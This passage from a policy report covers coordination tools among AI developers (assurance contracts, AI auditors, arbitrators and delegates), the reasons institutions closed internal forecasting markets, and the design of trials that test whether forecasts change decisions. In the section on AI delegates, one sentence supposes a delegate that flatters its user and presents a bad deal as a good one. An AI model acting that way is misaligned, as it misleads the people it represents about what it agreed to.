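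Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts, returning people's money if a project misses its target. Governments use them too. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. Countries outside it still benefit from other countries' cuts, like the firm that stays out when only four have to sign. Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. This resembles an offer to enter an assurance contract, but Anthropic did not name the firms that would have to join or specify how long the slowdown would last.

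### Paying people to sign

A pledge that would benefit everyone can still fail because nobody expects it to succeed. A firm that is sure another will refuse gains nothing by signing, so even a small legal bill is enough to deter it. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) makes the same point about Kickstarter, where good projects can fail because people expect each other not to contribute.

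In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract as a remedy. It pays signers a bonus if the pledge fails. Suppose all five firms have to sign and a sponsor promises 0.5 to every signer if they don't. A firm that signs now gets 2 if the pledge succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, while a firm that stays out gets nothing either way. Signing is better whatever the firm expects of the others, so all five should sign and the sponsor should never have to pay.

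The bonus helps less when four signatures are enough, because staying out is still worth 4 if the other four sign. In the earlier example, the bonus would raise the chance of success from 46% to about 59%.

In laboratory experiments on crowdfunding, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents this work as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's view that decentralised markets can't provide the right amount of public goods, such as a dike that protects a whole neighbourhood. The experiments are encouraging, but the participants weren't competing for the same customers, and the sums would be far larger for AI firms. If a delay cost each of five firms $3 billion, a bonus in the same proportion as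 in the experiments would cost the sponsor $2 billion when four firms signed and the fifth refused. In theory a much smaller bonus would work, but a company's board might ignore it.

Neither contract stops a firm from signing and then secretly carrying on. If the other four keep their word, a firm that cheats gains 4 instead of 2. If inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it, the penalty has to be more than 3.3 to make cheating worse than complying on average. With a 90% chance, a penalty of just over 2.2 is enough. Better inspection therefore lets a pledge work with smaller penalties, which firms are more likely to accept.

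### Checking promises without exposing secrets

Firms may resist inspection because inspectors could reveal their methods to a rival. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI auditors as a solution. Two firms agree on the questions the auditor should answer, such as whether either has used its new model for AI research in the past 60 days. The auditor searches each firm's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both firms, along with how confident it is that it saw everything it needed. Afterward, the auditor's operators delete the firms' data.

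Forethought considers this one of the harder designs to build, because its most useful versions need extremely reliable technology. A firm could feed the auditor false records, or the auditor's operator could leak the real ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an early pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep its contents from outsiders. The enclave ran only after both parties had approved, and it added less than 5% in computing overhead. However, the outside party could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine, so a rival would still have had to trust Google on that point.

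Forethought also proposes AI arbitrators for disputes about whether somebody has broken an agreement. Before signing, the parties would confirm that the system interpreted their contract correctly. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents, interview both parties, and give a decision with reasons. It could also release money that the parties had set aside as a penalty. The loser could pay for a human review or go to court. Current systems struggle to judge conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, so Forethought suggests starting with minor disputes, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one and comparing their decisions.

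A third design gives each party an AI delegate that negotiates for it through a neutral mediator. Suppose one firm would accept a delay of up to ten weeks and another up to six. Each tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator proposes six weeks. The first firm doesn't have to reveal to the second that it would have accepted a longer delay. But a firm that prefers a short delay can falsely claim that its limit is three weeks, and Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can remove every incentive to lie.

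*Habermolt* (2026) applies the idea to public debate, using AI delegates that deliberate on people's behalf. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write their own and come back as the discussion develops, which few have time to do. Delegates would save them that effort, provided they represent people accurately. A delegate that tells its user what they want to hear could agree to a bad deal and present it as a good one.

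### Cartels and coups

Criminals and conspirators also have trouble trusting each other. Five companies that want to fix prices, or five generals who want to overthrow a government, may each be willing to act only if the others do. A secret pledge that binds them once all five have signed would help them, as would an auditor that could confirm each one's loyalty without exposing the plot. Societies are safer partly because conspirators have no court to enforce their agreements.

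Forethought raises this objection itself and calls it serious. It answers that somebody will almost certainly build these tools anyway, that better coordination may be close to necessary for handling advanced AI safely, and that the rest of society can use the tools to resist conspirators. The first point is a good reason to influence how people build the tools, but a weaker reason to build them sooner. The last depends on the public adopting them as quickly as a small group with a great deal to gain, yet Forethought expects wealthy users to benefit first. The field already receives public money through ARIA, a British government research agency, which has a programme on helping AI agents coordinate securely.

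Open facilitation carries little of this risk, because a public list of statements would not help companies fix prices. Confidential verification carries much more, and it is also the tool that rival AI developers most need. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring the parties to register any confidential agreement with a competition authority, which would know who had signed and for what purpose without seeing their technical secrets. Developers would need to involve that authority in any case, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law.

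## Why institutions have stopped using these systems

A forecasting system can be accurate and even popular without anyone acting on its forecasts. Several governments and companies have built such systems, run them for years and then closed them. There are at least five explanations for this, and none fits every case.

### The Pentagon's cancelled market

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where people would bet small sums on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Robin Hanson helped design it. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it at a press conference as a market in terrorism. Its website had displayed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and on a North Korean missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. John Poindexter,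 who ran the office responsible and was already under attack over a surveillance programme, resigned soon afterwards.

Nobody had made a trade, so the market's accuracy played no part in the decision. Some critics feared that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks, but the sums at stake were too small for that to be worthwhile. The project failed because the public found it grotesque and its sponsors had not prepared a response.

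### The intelligence agencies' market

Seven years later, the US intelligence agencies opened their own prediction market on a classified network. Traders used points instead of money, so nobody could be accused of profiting from a war. According to Samotin and colleagues, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Stastny and Lehner found this market more accurate than the agencies' written reports, though Mandel disputed the comparison.

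One of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. That is one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. Even if the true number was five times the estimate, the agencies cited the market at most about ten times a year.

IARPA, which had paid for the market, develops new methods and leaves other agencies to operate them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a while and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running it was not their job, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's prediction polls were used even less. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include a poll's results in a finished report.

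Other American programmes ended similarly. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) counts a dozen forecasting projects that DARPA and IARPA launched between 2008 and 2018, nearly all of which had ended by early 2021. Some had run their course. Others succeeded as research but did not get a permanent budget, a gap that defence officials call the "valley of death".

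### What 25 officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers grouped their answers under five obstacles, and one person could mention several.

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it | Typical comment |
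|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | Decision-makers can't act on a number |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the system's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try it |
| Opaque methods | 8% | People distrust a figure they can't trace |

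One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a lasting record of their mistakes. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. A third, who had worked as an analyst, had assumed its users were bored and "did not have an actual job".

Another official argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That is true whenever both figures would lead to the same decision. But Ciocca and colleagues describe a case in which a number might have mattered a great deal. In 1961 American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

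Most people who mentioned a lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would start including it.

These percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers mostly approached people they knew through forecasting projects or earlier research, and one of the three, Michael Horowitz, had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. They mainly asked how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, then inferred the obstacles from the remedies people proposed. An official who said the system needed a champion could count as evidence that decision-makers lacked interest. The top three obstacles came up in 15, 14 and 12 interviews, so a few more interviews could have changed their order. Hardly anyone complained that the market was hard to use, perhaps because very few had tried to use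 it in a report. One interviewee said its prices were awkward to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources.

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story calls the emphasis on office politics and ignorance self-serving, because it lets forecasters avoid asking whether their product is any good. He advises against internal markets and tournaments even when leaders are keen on them.

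### Two markets at Google

Google has run two internal prediction markets. Schwarz (2024), who founded the second, recounts the history of both in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

Bo Cowgill, now an economist at Columbia University, started Google's first prediction market, Prophit, with several engineers in April 2005. Over the next three years, about a fifth of Google's staff placed bets, competing for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. The markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, and Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page. The markets changed what executives did at least once. Google had been trying to fill a senior post for six quarters, and traders gave it very little chance of filling it in the next. One executive joked at a company meeting about the traders' "lack of brown-nosing", and management then made some hard decisions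 and filled the post on time.

Google saw this internal version as a trial for a public product. To get around American gambling laws, it joined Microsoft and Yahoo in asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to permit prediction markets. But after the 2008 financial crisis, politicians were reluctant to loosen financial rules, and the effort stalled in 2010. Cowgill found it hard to get engineers, the founders moved on, and the last markets paid out in 2011. He later wrote that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

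Schwarz launched the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020, a month after Google sent its staff home because of Covid-19. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had used it, ten times as many as had used Prophit. Several times, traders gave high probabilities to pandemic policies long before Google adopted them. From the start, Schwarz wanted the market to influence decisions, and offered forecasts to one division after another. Most managers were supportive, but few would commit staff or money.

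Most of the managers responsible for planning and buying computers, land and power for Google's data centres accepted that Gleangen would make their forecasts more accurate. If those forecasts were too high, Google could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and if they were too low, its main products could run short of computing power. But hundreds of people produced or used the forecasts, and the managers' own bosses judged them on whether the forecasting process was transparent, adjustable and accountable, and worked with other systems. Google also used the process to decide which parts of the company got scarce resources. A more accurate forecast from outside the process would have brought the managers little credit and might have upset those arrangements.

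In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest on language models. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's top executives. Many employees who worked on language models were much less surprised, so the company had the kind of knowledge a prediction market is supposed to bring out. But executives needed to know when Microsoft would add a language model to Outlook and how large OpenAI's next model would be, and the contest had asked those questions only about Gmail and Google's own next model.

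Schwarz concluded that companies should start with questions about competitors. A forecast that a rival will launch early does not embarrass the company's own managers or require anyone to share confidential project data.

Google's behavioural economics team took over Gleangen in 2022, and Schwarz left that October. In August 2024 the team was still running the market and still working out how to make the forecasts useful to senior managers.

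### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for its own staff, in April 2020. A year later, 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. The tournament had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, announced that both programmes would ask their forecasters the same questions about AI and other technologies.

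*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by the executive director of the Swift Centre, mentions that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. The essay does not name the market, but it is probably Cosmic Bazaar. The government does not seem to have announced a date or a reason. It was still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers of ready-made software to come forward. It is unclear whether it bought any.

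INFER's end is better documented. It began in 2020 as Foretell, a project at Georgetown University. The University of Maryland and the software company Cultivate Labs relaunched it as INFER in 2022 with seed money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2024 it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND wanted to make the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy.

RAND's review of 2024 lists forecasts on Chinese chip-making equipment, Russian propaganda and African security, which RAND researchers planned to use in their work. An unnamed US government body also commissioned forecasts about possible conflicts. The review describes what the forecasts would inform but gives no example of a decision they changed.

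The programme has since ended, and RAND has closed the platform, leaving a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions over seven seasons. The seasons RAND lists run from 2020 to 2026, so the closure came in 2026. RAND gave no reason in its notice. That year it also published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which presents forecasting as a useful addition to the intelligence agencies' methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* had earlier urged those agencies to try crowd forecasting again and suggested that the RAND initiative could host the trial.

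### Threatened status

Hanson thinks organisations reject prediction markets because accurate forecasts expose hypocrisy and take away excuses. Yagudin and colleagues quote his example of a hiring committee whose chair may claim to want the best candidate for the company while looking for a decent one who will also be an ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would make this motive hard to hide. Similarly, a manager who has confidently promised to meet a deadline will not welcome a public market price that implies a 15% chance of meeting it.

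This fits some of what the intelligence officials said about hierarchy and fear of being held to account. It also fits what a vice-president said at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, where Schwarz built a small market in 2019. He said the market's forecasts would spread safety information between divisions, then added that his own division was trying to restrict such information.

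This theory explains Prophit's closure poorly. Google's executives put up with the harsh odds and even acted on them, and the project ended because of regulation and staffing. Nuño Sempere, one of Yagudin's co-authors, points out that companies happily buy software that predicts sales or staff turnover, which can embarrass managers just as badly. This may be because managers choose that software themselves and can often adjust its output, as Google's planners wanted to. The theory is hard to test because somebody who blocks a market to protect their position will normally give another reason.

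Institutions can also have sound reasons to keep a forecast from the public, though these don't justify ignoring it in private. During the pandemic, volunteers on Metaculus could simply report how likely they thought each outcome was, but a public health agency had to persuade millions of people with different beliefs to act together, and plain probabilities may not have been the best way to do that.

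### Cost above value

Sempere prefers a simpler explanation, that the markets weren't worth their cost. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, that question costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. Yagudin and colleagues guess that Google's staff spent about $1.5 million worth of time on its market, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The benefits can be small even when the forecasts are good. A manager who learns that a project will be late may still not know how to speed it up. And large companies often know what they should do but can't get everyone to agree to it.

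The contest on language models fits this account well, because Google paid for forecasts about the wrong company. The data centres do not fit it, because hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake and even a slight improvement would probably have paid for the market many times over. But the savings would have gone to Google, while the planners would have borne the risk of changing their process, so the market could have been worth its cost to Google without being worth adopting for the planners.

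For the intelligence market the argument is partly circular. Forecasts that nobody reads have no value, but that doesn't explain why nobody read them.

Sempere also reasons that if markets were as good as their supporters say, companies such as Google and Microsoft would have kept using them. How much this proves depends on why each company stopped. Suppose half of all companies that try a worthwhile tool keep it, and one in ten keeps a worthless one. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a tool is worthwhile should lower that to 36% after seeing one company drop it, and to 5% after seeing five do so independently. If all five dropped it because middle managers everywhere dislike being measured, the figure should stay near 36%. Yagudin's co-author Eli Lifland was unsure how far to trust this kind of evidence, partly because managers may not notice modest improvements in their decisions.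 The argument is weaker still for government agencies, which have no competitors to overtake them if they give up something useful.

### Too few forecasters

In Story's experience, most people don't enjoy forecasting, and much the same small group uses all the public forecasting sites. An employer with 100,000 staff can still find enough forecasters, because it needs only the hundred or so who are keenest, but a smaller employer will struggle to.

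Gleangen had a little over 1,000 active traders a month when Google employed nearly 190,000 people, or about one in 190. At that rate, an institution would need almost 19,000 employees to have 100 active traders. Even getting that share of employees to trade took effort. Schwarz wrote over a thousand markets and once spent a weekend putting up flyers in Google's bathrooms.

A shortage of participants is a good explanation of why small organisations don't start such systems or soon abandon them, but it does not explain the closures described here. The intelligence market, Cosmic Bazaar and INFER each attracted thousands of people, many of whom took part because they enjoyed it.

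### Numbers that never reach the minister

The Swift Centre's director once led the British Treasury's team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine and worked with ministers who "couldn't read a graph properly". If a paper for a minister included a percentage, the private office or a senior official would probably send it back as too technical. The director has asked dozens of policy officials about large forecasting reports. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and some had never heard of the forecasting platforms.

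In the American case, the forecasts were left out one stage earlier, because analysts seldom put them in reports. One official in Samotin's study thought readers struggled with probabilities that came without reasons. INFER addressed this by collecting 183,752 written rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. But that was nearly 450 per question, and somebody still had to condense them into a paragraph that a busy official would read.

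Google executives could see Prophit's prices whenever they opened the staff website, so filtering does not explain what happened there. Some leaders are also interested in numbers. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, said it would help to have "estimates of the relevant betting odds".

The director thinks a forecast is most useful when it shows that two people in the same room disagree by 40 percentage points, a gap that words such as "likely" can hide. If so, a forecasting exercise can improve the advice a minister receives even if officials remove every number from the final paper. A count of citations, like the one for the intelligence market, would not include that benefit. The director knows the field well but, like Story, gains if institutions choose the Swift Centre's workshops and briefings over markets and tournaments.

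### Nobody's job

The explanation that fits the most cases is that nobody was responsible for running the system after its inventors finished. The intelligence market passed from IARPA to the National Intelligence Council and back. Prophit depended on a few enthusiasts and faded when they left. At Hewlett-Packard, use of the market seems to have ended with the company's academic collaboration. Three research organisations hosted INFER in six years, and they could supply forecasts to government but couldn't require anyone there to use them.

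Gleangen did get a permanent team, and it was running nearly two years after its founder left. But the team was still looking for ways to make it matter to senior managers. An owner can keep a system running without getting anyone to adopt it. Cosmic Bazaar also had an owner, the office that oversees standards of intelligence assessment across the British government. If that was the market Britain closed, having an owner was not enough to keep it open.

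Many of the American officials wanted to go further than naming an owner, and 60% said analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. One said that anything not written into law was "too loose" to survive. Others expected analysts to resent the rule or treat it as a formality.

Leaders' lack of interest could explain both why nobody wanted to own the market and why analysts saw no benefit in citing it. Agencies compete for programmes that their leaders value, and the National Intelligence Council would probably not have given the market back if the White House had regularly asked for its prices. Samotin and colleagues also point to policymakers' lack of interest, which they consider the most fundamental of the obstacles they found.

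### When stopping was the right decision

The intelligence market's running costs are not public, but the staff time may have been worth roughly $2.4 million, if each of the 190,000 forecasts took ten minutes and an hour of an analyst's time cost $75. That is between $120,000 and $240,000 for each of the 10 to 20 reports that cited the market. On those terms, it was reasonable for officials to end the funding in 2020. But the agencies may have been wrong to ignore the market for the ten years before that, since a quarter of a million dollars is very little if a forecast helps to prevent one bad decision about a war.

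Other institutions stopped because they already had what they needed. Story compares forecasting tournaments to medieval jousting, which was a good way to find strong fighters but not to fight a war. Once a tournament has identified the best forecasters, an institution can close it and consult them directly, as long as it occasionally holds another to find new ones. Story would make an exception for subjects on which people have strong reasons to mislead or are too emotional to judge well, such as a new epidemic, because a running record of who was right is valuable in itself in those cases.

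Small organisations are also usually right not to run their own market. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that such organisations use an outside platform for questions about the wider world, and start internally with something simple, such as a single Delphi exercise on how much a planned project is worth.

Since most of these systems closed, AI has made it possible to produce forecasts cheaply and without participants, so cost and a shortage of forecasters are now much weaker reasons not to have a forecasting system. The other obstacles remain, because an AI forecast can still embarrass a manager and a private office can still remove it from a minister's papers. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, have also told the Swift Centre's director that once their tools worked reasonably well, officials wanted help working out which questions to ask more than they wanted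 another probability.

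## Setting up a trial and measuring whether decisions change

A ministry, regulator or AI company can learn a lot in a year about whether forecasts affect what it does. It needs a series of similar decisions, a record of what decision-makers meant to do before they saw a forecast, and some decisions for which they see no forecast. One of the best-documented trials with officials took place in the Czech Republic. It had no comparison group of decisions made without forecasts, but its organisers wrote frankly about how much work the other parts of a trial involve.

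### Fifty-four questions for Czech officials

From October 2022 to March 2023, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities ran a tournament called Forecasting for Policy on a private section of the Metaculus website. It worked with 16 partner institutions and departments, most of them in the Czech government. Each chose a topic and helped turn it into a few questions, 54 in all. An average of 72 forecasters took part, and the partners received 16 reports with the forecasts and the reasons for them.

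Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* reports that the education ministry asked about the demand for teachers, the health ministry about the fading of Covid-19, and the justice ministry about forensic experts. The organisers avoided foreign policy and intelligence because they wanted to try forecasting in other fields.

A few partners acted on their reports. Officials drew on one report as they redesigned debt relief with too few staff and under strong lobbying. Slovakia's finance ministry wanted probabilities for extreme economic outcomes in Europe to compare with its own estimates. Other partners said they had used their reports, but the organisers saw no evidence of it.

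The most striking case predates the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, widely quoted estimates put the number of refugees reaching the Czech Republic that year in the tens of thousands. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' answers to build scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000, and included them in a joint study on integrating the refugees, which several ministries used to plan housing, schooling and employment support. More than 430,000 people came. Nobody recorded what the ministries would have planned without the forecast, so its effect on their plans is unknown.

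Participants in an earlier tournament spent 946 person-days on 24 main questions and a few extra ones, according to Czech Priorities' *Czech forecasting project summary* (2022). In 2021, 848 people registered, 534 passed a compulsory training session and 238 finished all four rounds. Their time would have cost about $142,000 at $150 a day. Most of it was free to the organisers, who paid only prizes of $100 to $1,500 for the 30 best forecasters and $100 for each of the 20 best comments.

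In the later tournament, the number of people active each week fell from about 160 to 40 over six months. The questions most useful to officials were often narrow and technical, which discouraged forecasters. Czech Priorities therefore planned to find good forecasters through tournaments on attractive, short-term questions, and then put the ministries' questions to a small group of them.

### Find the decision, then the owner

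Czech Priorities easily found officials who were curious about forecasting, but only about a quarter of its promising leads completed the process. At that rate, a trial that needs six officials should start with about 24. Partners seldom used the forecast if they had picked the topic because it would be generally useful or would support a case they were already making.

The organisers should therefore begin by asking each official what they have to decide in the next nine months, by what date, and what forecast would change their mind. If the official can't answer, it is better to move on than to spend weeks writing questions. Czech Priorities warns that an official who puts in that effort and gets nothing usable may turn against forecasting altogether.

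Decisions suited to a trial can be quite dull. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2020), a consultancy that began inside the British government, had 81 officials make forecasts and then asked departments for more practical questions. Its examples included when an essential IT upgrade would work and how many people would leave an overstretched team. A regulator might choose which AI developers to inspect, and an AI company might choose which customers can use a model that is good at hacking. Both make such choices repeatedly, so they can compare one decision with another.

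Before forecasting starts, the organisers should get a signed page naming the office that will run the system if the trial succeeds, the budget it will use and the result that counts as success. Several earlier systems closed because no one was responsible for them, and an office that won't sign before the trial is unlikely to take on the system afterwards.

Buying outside help can use up much of a one-year trial. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* reports interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials, but there was not enough money to last through a six-month procurement process. A one-year trial should therefore use existing staff or an existing contract if it can. This allows about three months to find decisions and an owner, eight to collect results and one to analyse them.

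### A panel or a workshop

A half-day workshop suits a single large decision. The official's advisers each write down their probabilities, compare them and argue about the largest differences. With eight people, this takes 32 person-hours plus preparation.

A standing panel makes sense when an institution faces similar decisions repeatedly. If 12 forecasters spend 45 minutes on each of 24 questions, they need 216 hours in total. An institution without scored forecasters can use some from an outside group, or use AI systems with good forecasting records and have a few people check the systems' reasoning. Czech Priorities found that forecasters cared who would use their answers, so the panel should be told what the institution did with each forecast.

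Either group should have some training first, which can be short. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed surveys of 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Some of the officials, chosen at random, read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and had a better mean Brier score than the others (0.274 against 0.291).

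Even the trained group scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. But running the survey and giving each participant feedback took about 20 minutes of staff time per group, so both are easy to add to a trial.

In an English trial reported in *Good Judgement and Social Work Decision-Making*, Wilkins, Foster and colleagues (2020) asked 283 social workers and students to read real referrals and forecast what would happen, for example whether a child would come into care within 12 weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of three short online training exercises or to a control group. None of the exercises significantly improved accuracy. But with 47 to 94 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only improvements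 about twice as large as Friedman's or larger, so the two results are compatible.

### Fitting the forecast into the memo

The Swift Centre ran a competition in 2026 in which people used its forecasts on five AI topics to write advice for a named political leader. They had to use a four-page template similar to the ones British officials use. The organiser envisaged an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The best time to reach that official is after the leader has asked for options and before anyone has drafted the recommendation. The competition attracted 29 entries, though good entries don't show that leaders would act on the advice.

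A ministry could put the forecast in one sentence on the memo's first page, follow it with a paragraph of reasons, and keep the details in an annex. Czech partners liked reports of three to ten pages that covered a handful of questions. They were reluctant to put probabilities in one chapter of a long document that had none elsewhere, so a short memo on a single decision is a better place to start.

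*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) makes six recommendations to American intelligence agencies, based partly on 25 interviews. It recommends that they state forecasts as percentages, run both classified and unclassified platforms, potentially open to allies, and prefer polls to markets. It also recommends that they base forecasting in a central office, present each forecast with its context, and write the use of forecasts into the rules for analysts' work.

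The case for using percentages instead of words is strong, because the words are imprecise. Most of the experts interviewed took "moderately likely" to mean between 50% and 75%, and in official guidance "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%. One policymaker suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid false precision. The relevant context was who had answered, why the organisers chose them and what might make the event less likely.

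These recommendations are based on what prospective users said they wanted, and nobody has tested whether following them changes more decisions. INFER closed four years after Ciocca and colleagues described it as the future of American forecasting. For a first trial, percentages, context and a committed owner matter most. Classified platforms and new rules for analysts can wait until a result justifies them.

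### Recording the decision twice

Officials easily convince themselves afterwards that a forecast changed their mind, or that they had known the answer all along, so the trial uses a short, timestamped form instead of relying on memory. Before opening the forecast, the official writes down which option they would choose today, how likely they think the event is, and what probability would make them switch. They then read the forecast and answer the same questions again. The organisers later add the decision the institution made.

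Officials who don't get a forecast should also fill in the form twice, with the same interval in between. Writing down an intention may make people think harder or cling to their first choice, and the comparison is fair only if this affects both groups. The organisers should promise not to use the forms to assess anyone's performance, or officials will leave the first answer vague.

Advisers can record their own probabilities too. If the ministry should act above 10%, advisers who estimate 5% and 45% disagree about whether to act, but advisers who estimate 50% and 90% would both favour acting. The organisers should count how often advisers' estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, measure how far apart the estimates are, and check whether the final memo mentions the disagreement.

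A forecast may also improve a memo's reasoning without changing its recommendation, but organisers could use that claim to excuse any result. To test the claim, they can remove all mention of forecasts from the memos and ask readers who don't know which officials had a forecast to grade the reasoning.

### Twenty-four hospital grants

A health ministry has to decide over eight months whether to give each of 24 hospitals 400,000 to protect its computers. An attack would cost an unprotected hospital 4 million, so protection is worth buying when the chance of an attack is above 10%. A panel forecasts the chance of an attack on each hospital. The ministry shows officials the forecasts for 12 hospitals chosen at random and keeps the other 12 forecasts sealed until it has made its decisions.

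Suppose officials depart from their first choice in 6 of the 12 cases with a forecast and in 2 of the 12 without. The best estimate is that the forecasts caused four extra changes, because the two changes without a forecast suggest how often officials change their minds anyway. If the trial cost 60,000, including everyone's time, each extra change cost 15,000.

That estimate is very uncertain. Even if forecasts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 61 percentage points. The forecasts may have changed seven decisions, at a little over 8,000 each, or they may have changed none.

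If officials changed their minds on two decisions without forecasts, they would have to change their minds on at least eight with forecasts for the difference to meet the usual standard, which accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The table shows how many decisions a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting effects of different sizes, assuming officials change their minds 17% of the time without a forecast.

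| Share of decisions that change with a forecast | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|
| 76% | 24 |
| 50% | about 72 |
| 33% | about 230 |

A trial with 24 decisions can therefore reliably detect only a very large effect. Even if forecasts raised the share from 17% to 50%, the trial would miss the effect almost three times out of four. A non-significant result would be no reason to conclude that the forecasts were useless.

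One remedy is for three ministries to run the same trial and combine their results, which gives the 72 decisions in the middle row. They would need to agree beforehand on the form and on what counts as a change.

Another is to measure how far each official's own probability moves towards the panel's, not only whether the decision changes. The ministry can do this for all 24 hospitals because the panel has forecast each of them. If these movements have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 24 decisions are enough to detect an average extra movement of about 10 points. Officials may change their opinions without changing their decisions, but if their opinions don't move at all, their decisions probably won't change either.

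The ministry should also read all the forms. If an official wrote "refuse, 5%", saw a forecast of 25% and approved the grant the same afternoon, that record is better evidence that the forecast changed the decision than a tally is. Several such cases would justify a second year of the trial even without a statistically significant result.

A changed decision may be worse than the original. If the panel is well calibrated, approving a grant when it forecasts a 25% chance of an attack saves the ministry 600,000 on average, while approving one at 12% saves only 80,000. Attacks are too rare to test the panel's calibration within the year, since at an 8% chance each, only about two of the 24 hospitals would suffer one if none had protection. The panel and the officials should therefore also forecast questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a supplier will fix a known fault by 1 June,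 so that the organisers can compare their Brier scores.

Finally, the ministry should compare the median number of days from application to decision in the two groups. A week's delay may not matter for a grant but could be unacceptable for a decision on whether to shut down a hospital network.

### When to stop

The owner and the organisers should agree on stopping rules before the trial starts. The trial should stop if nobody has offered a dated decision after three months, since there would be nothing to test. It should also stop if the panel is clearly less accurate than the officials on the quick questions, or if the time records show that officials keep opening forecasts after they have signed.

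Halfway through the trial, six of the hospital decisions will have come with a forecast. If forecasts changed half of all decisions, the chance of seeing no change in six would be under 2%. So if none of the six changed, an institution can stop the trial unless a smaller effect would still be worth paying for.

A system can also survive because it makes the institution look thoughtful. One sign is an annual report that counts forecasts, users and workshops but names no decision. Another is officials requesting forecasts only after they have made up their minds. After reading the Swift Centre director's essay, someone who had spent over a decade as an analyst wrote that some big, expensive forecasts are mostly meant to protect the client when the conclusion is already fixed. In this analyst's experience, good clients want to question the forecaster about the assumptions behind the number.

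Selective quotation is easy to check if the organisers keep every forecast. Suppose six of the 12 forecasts support the officials' first choice, and the memos quote five forecasts, all supportive. A random choice of five would give that result less than 1% of the time.

If the owner is still unsure whether anyone uses the forecasts, the organisers can stop sending all except those about urgent dangers for a month, without announcing it, and see who asks for the missing ones.
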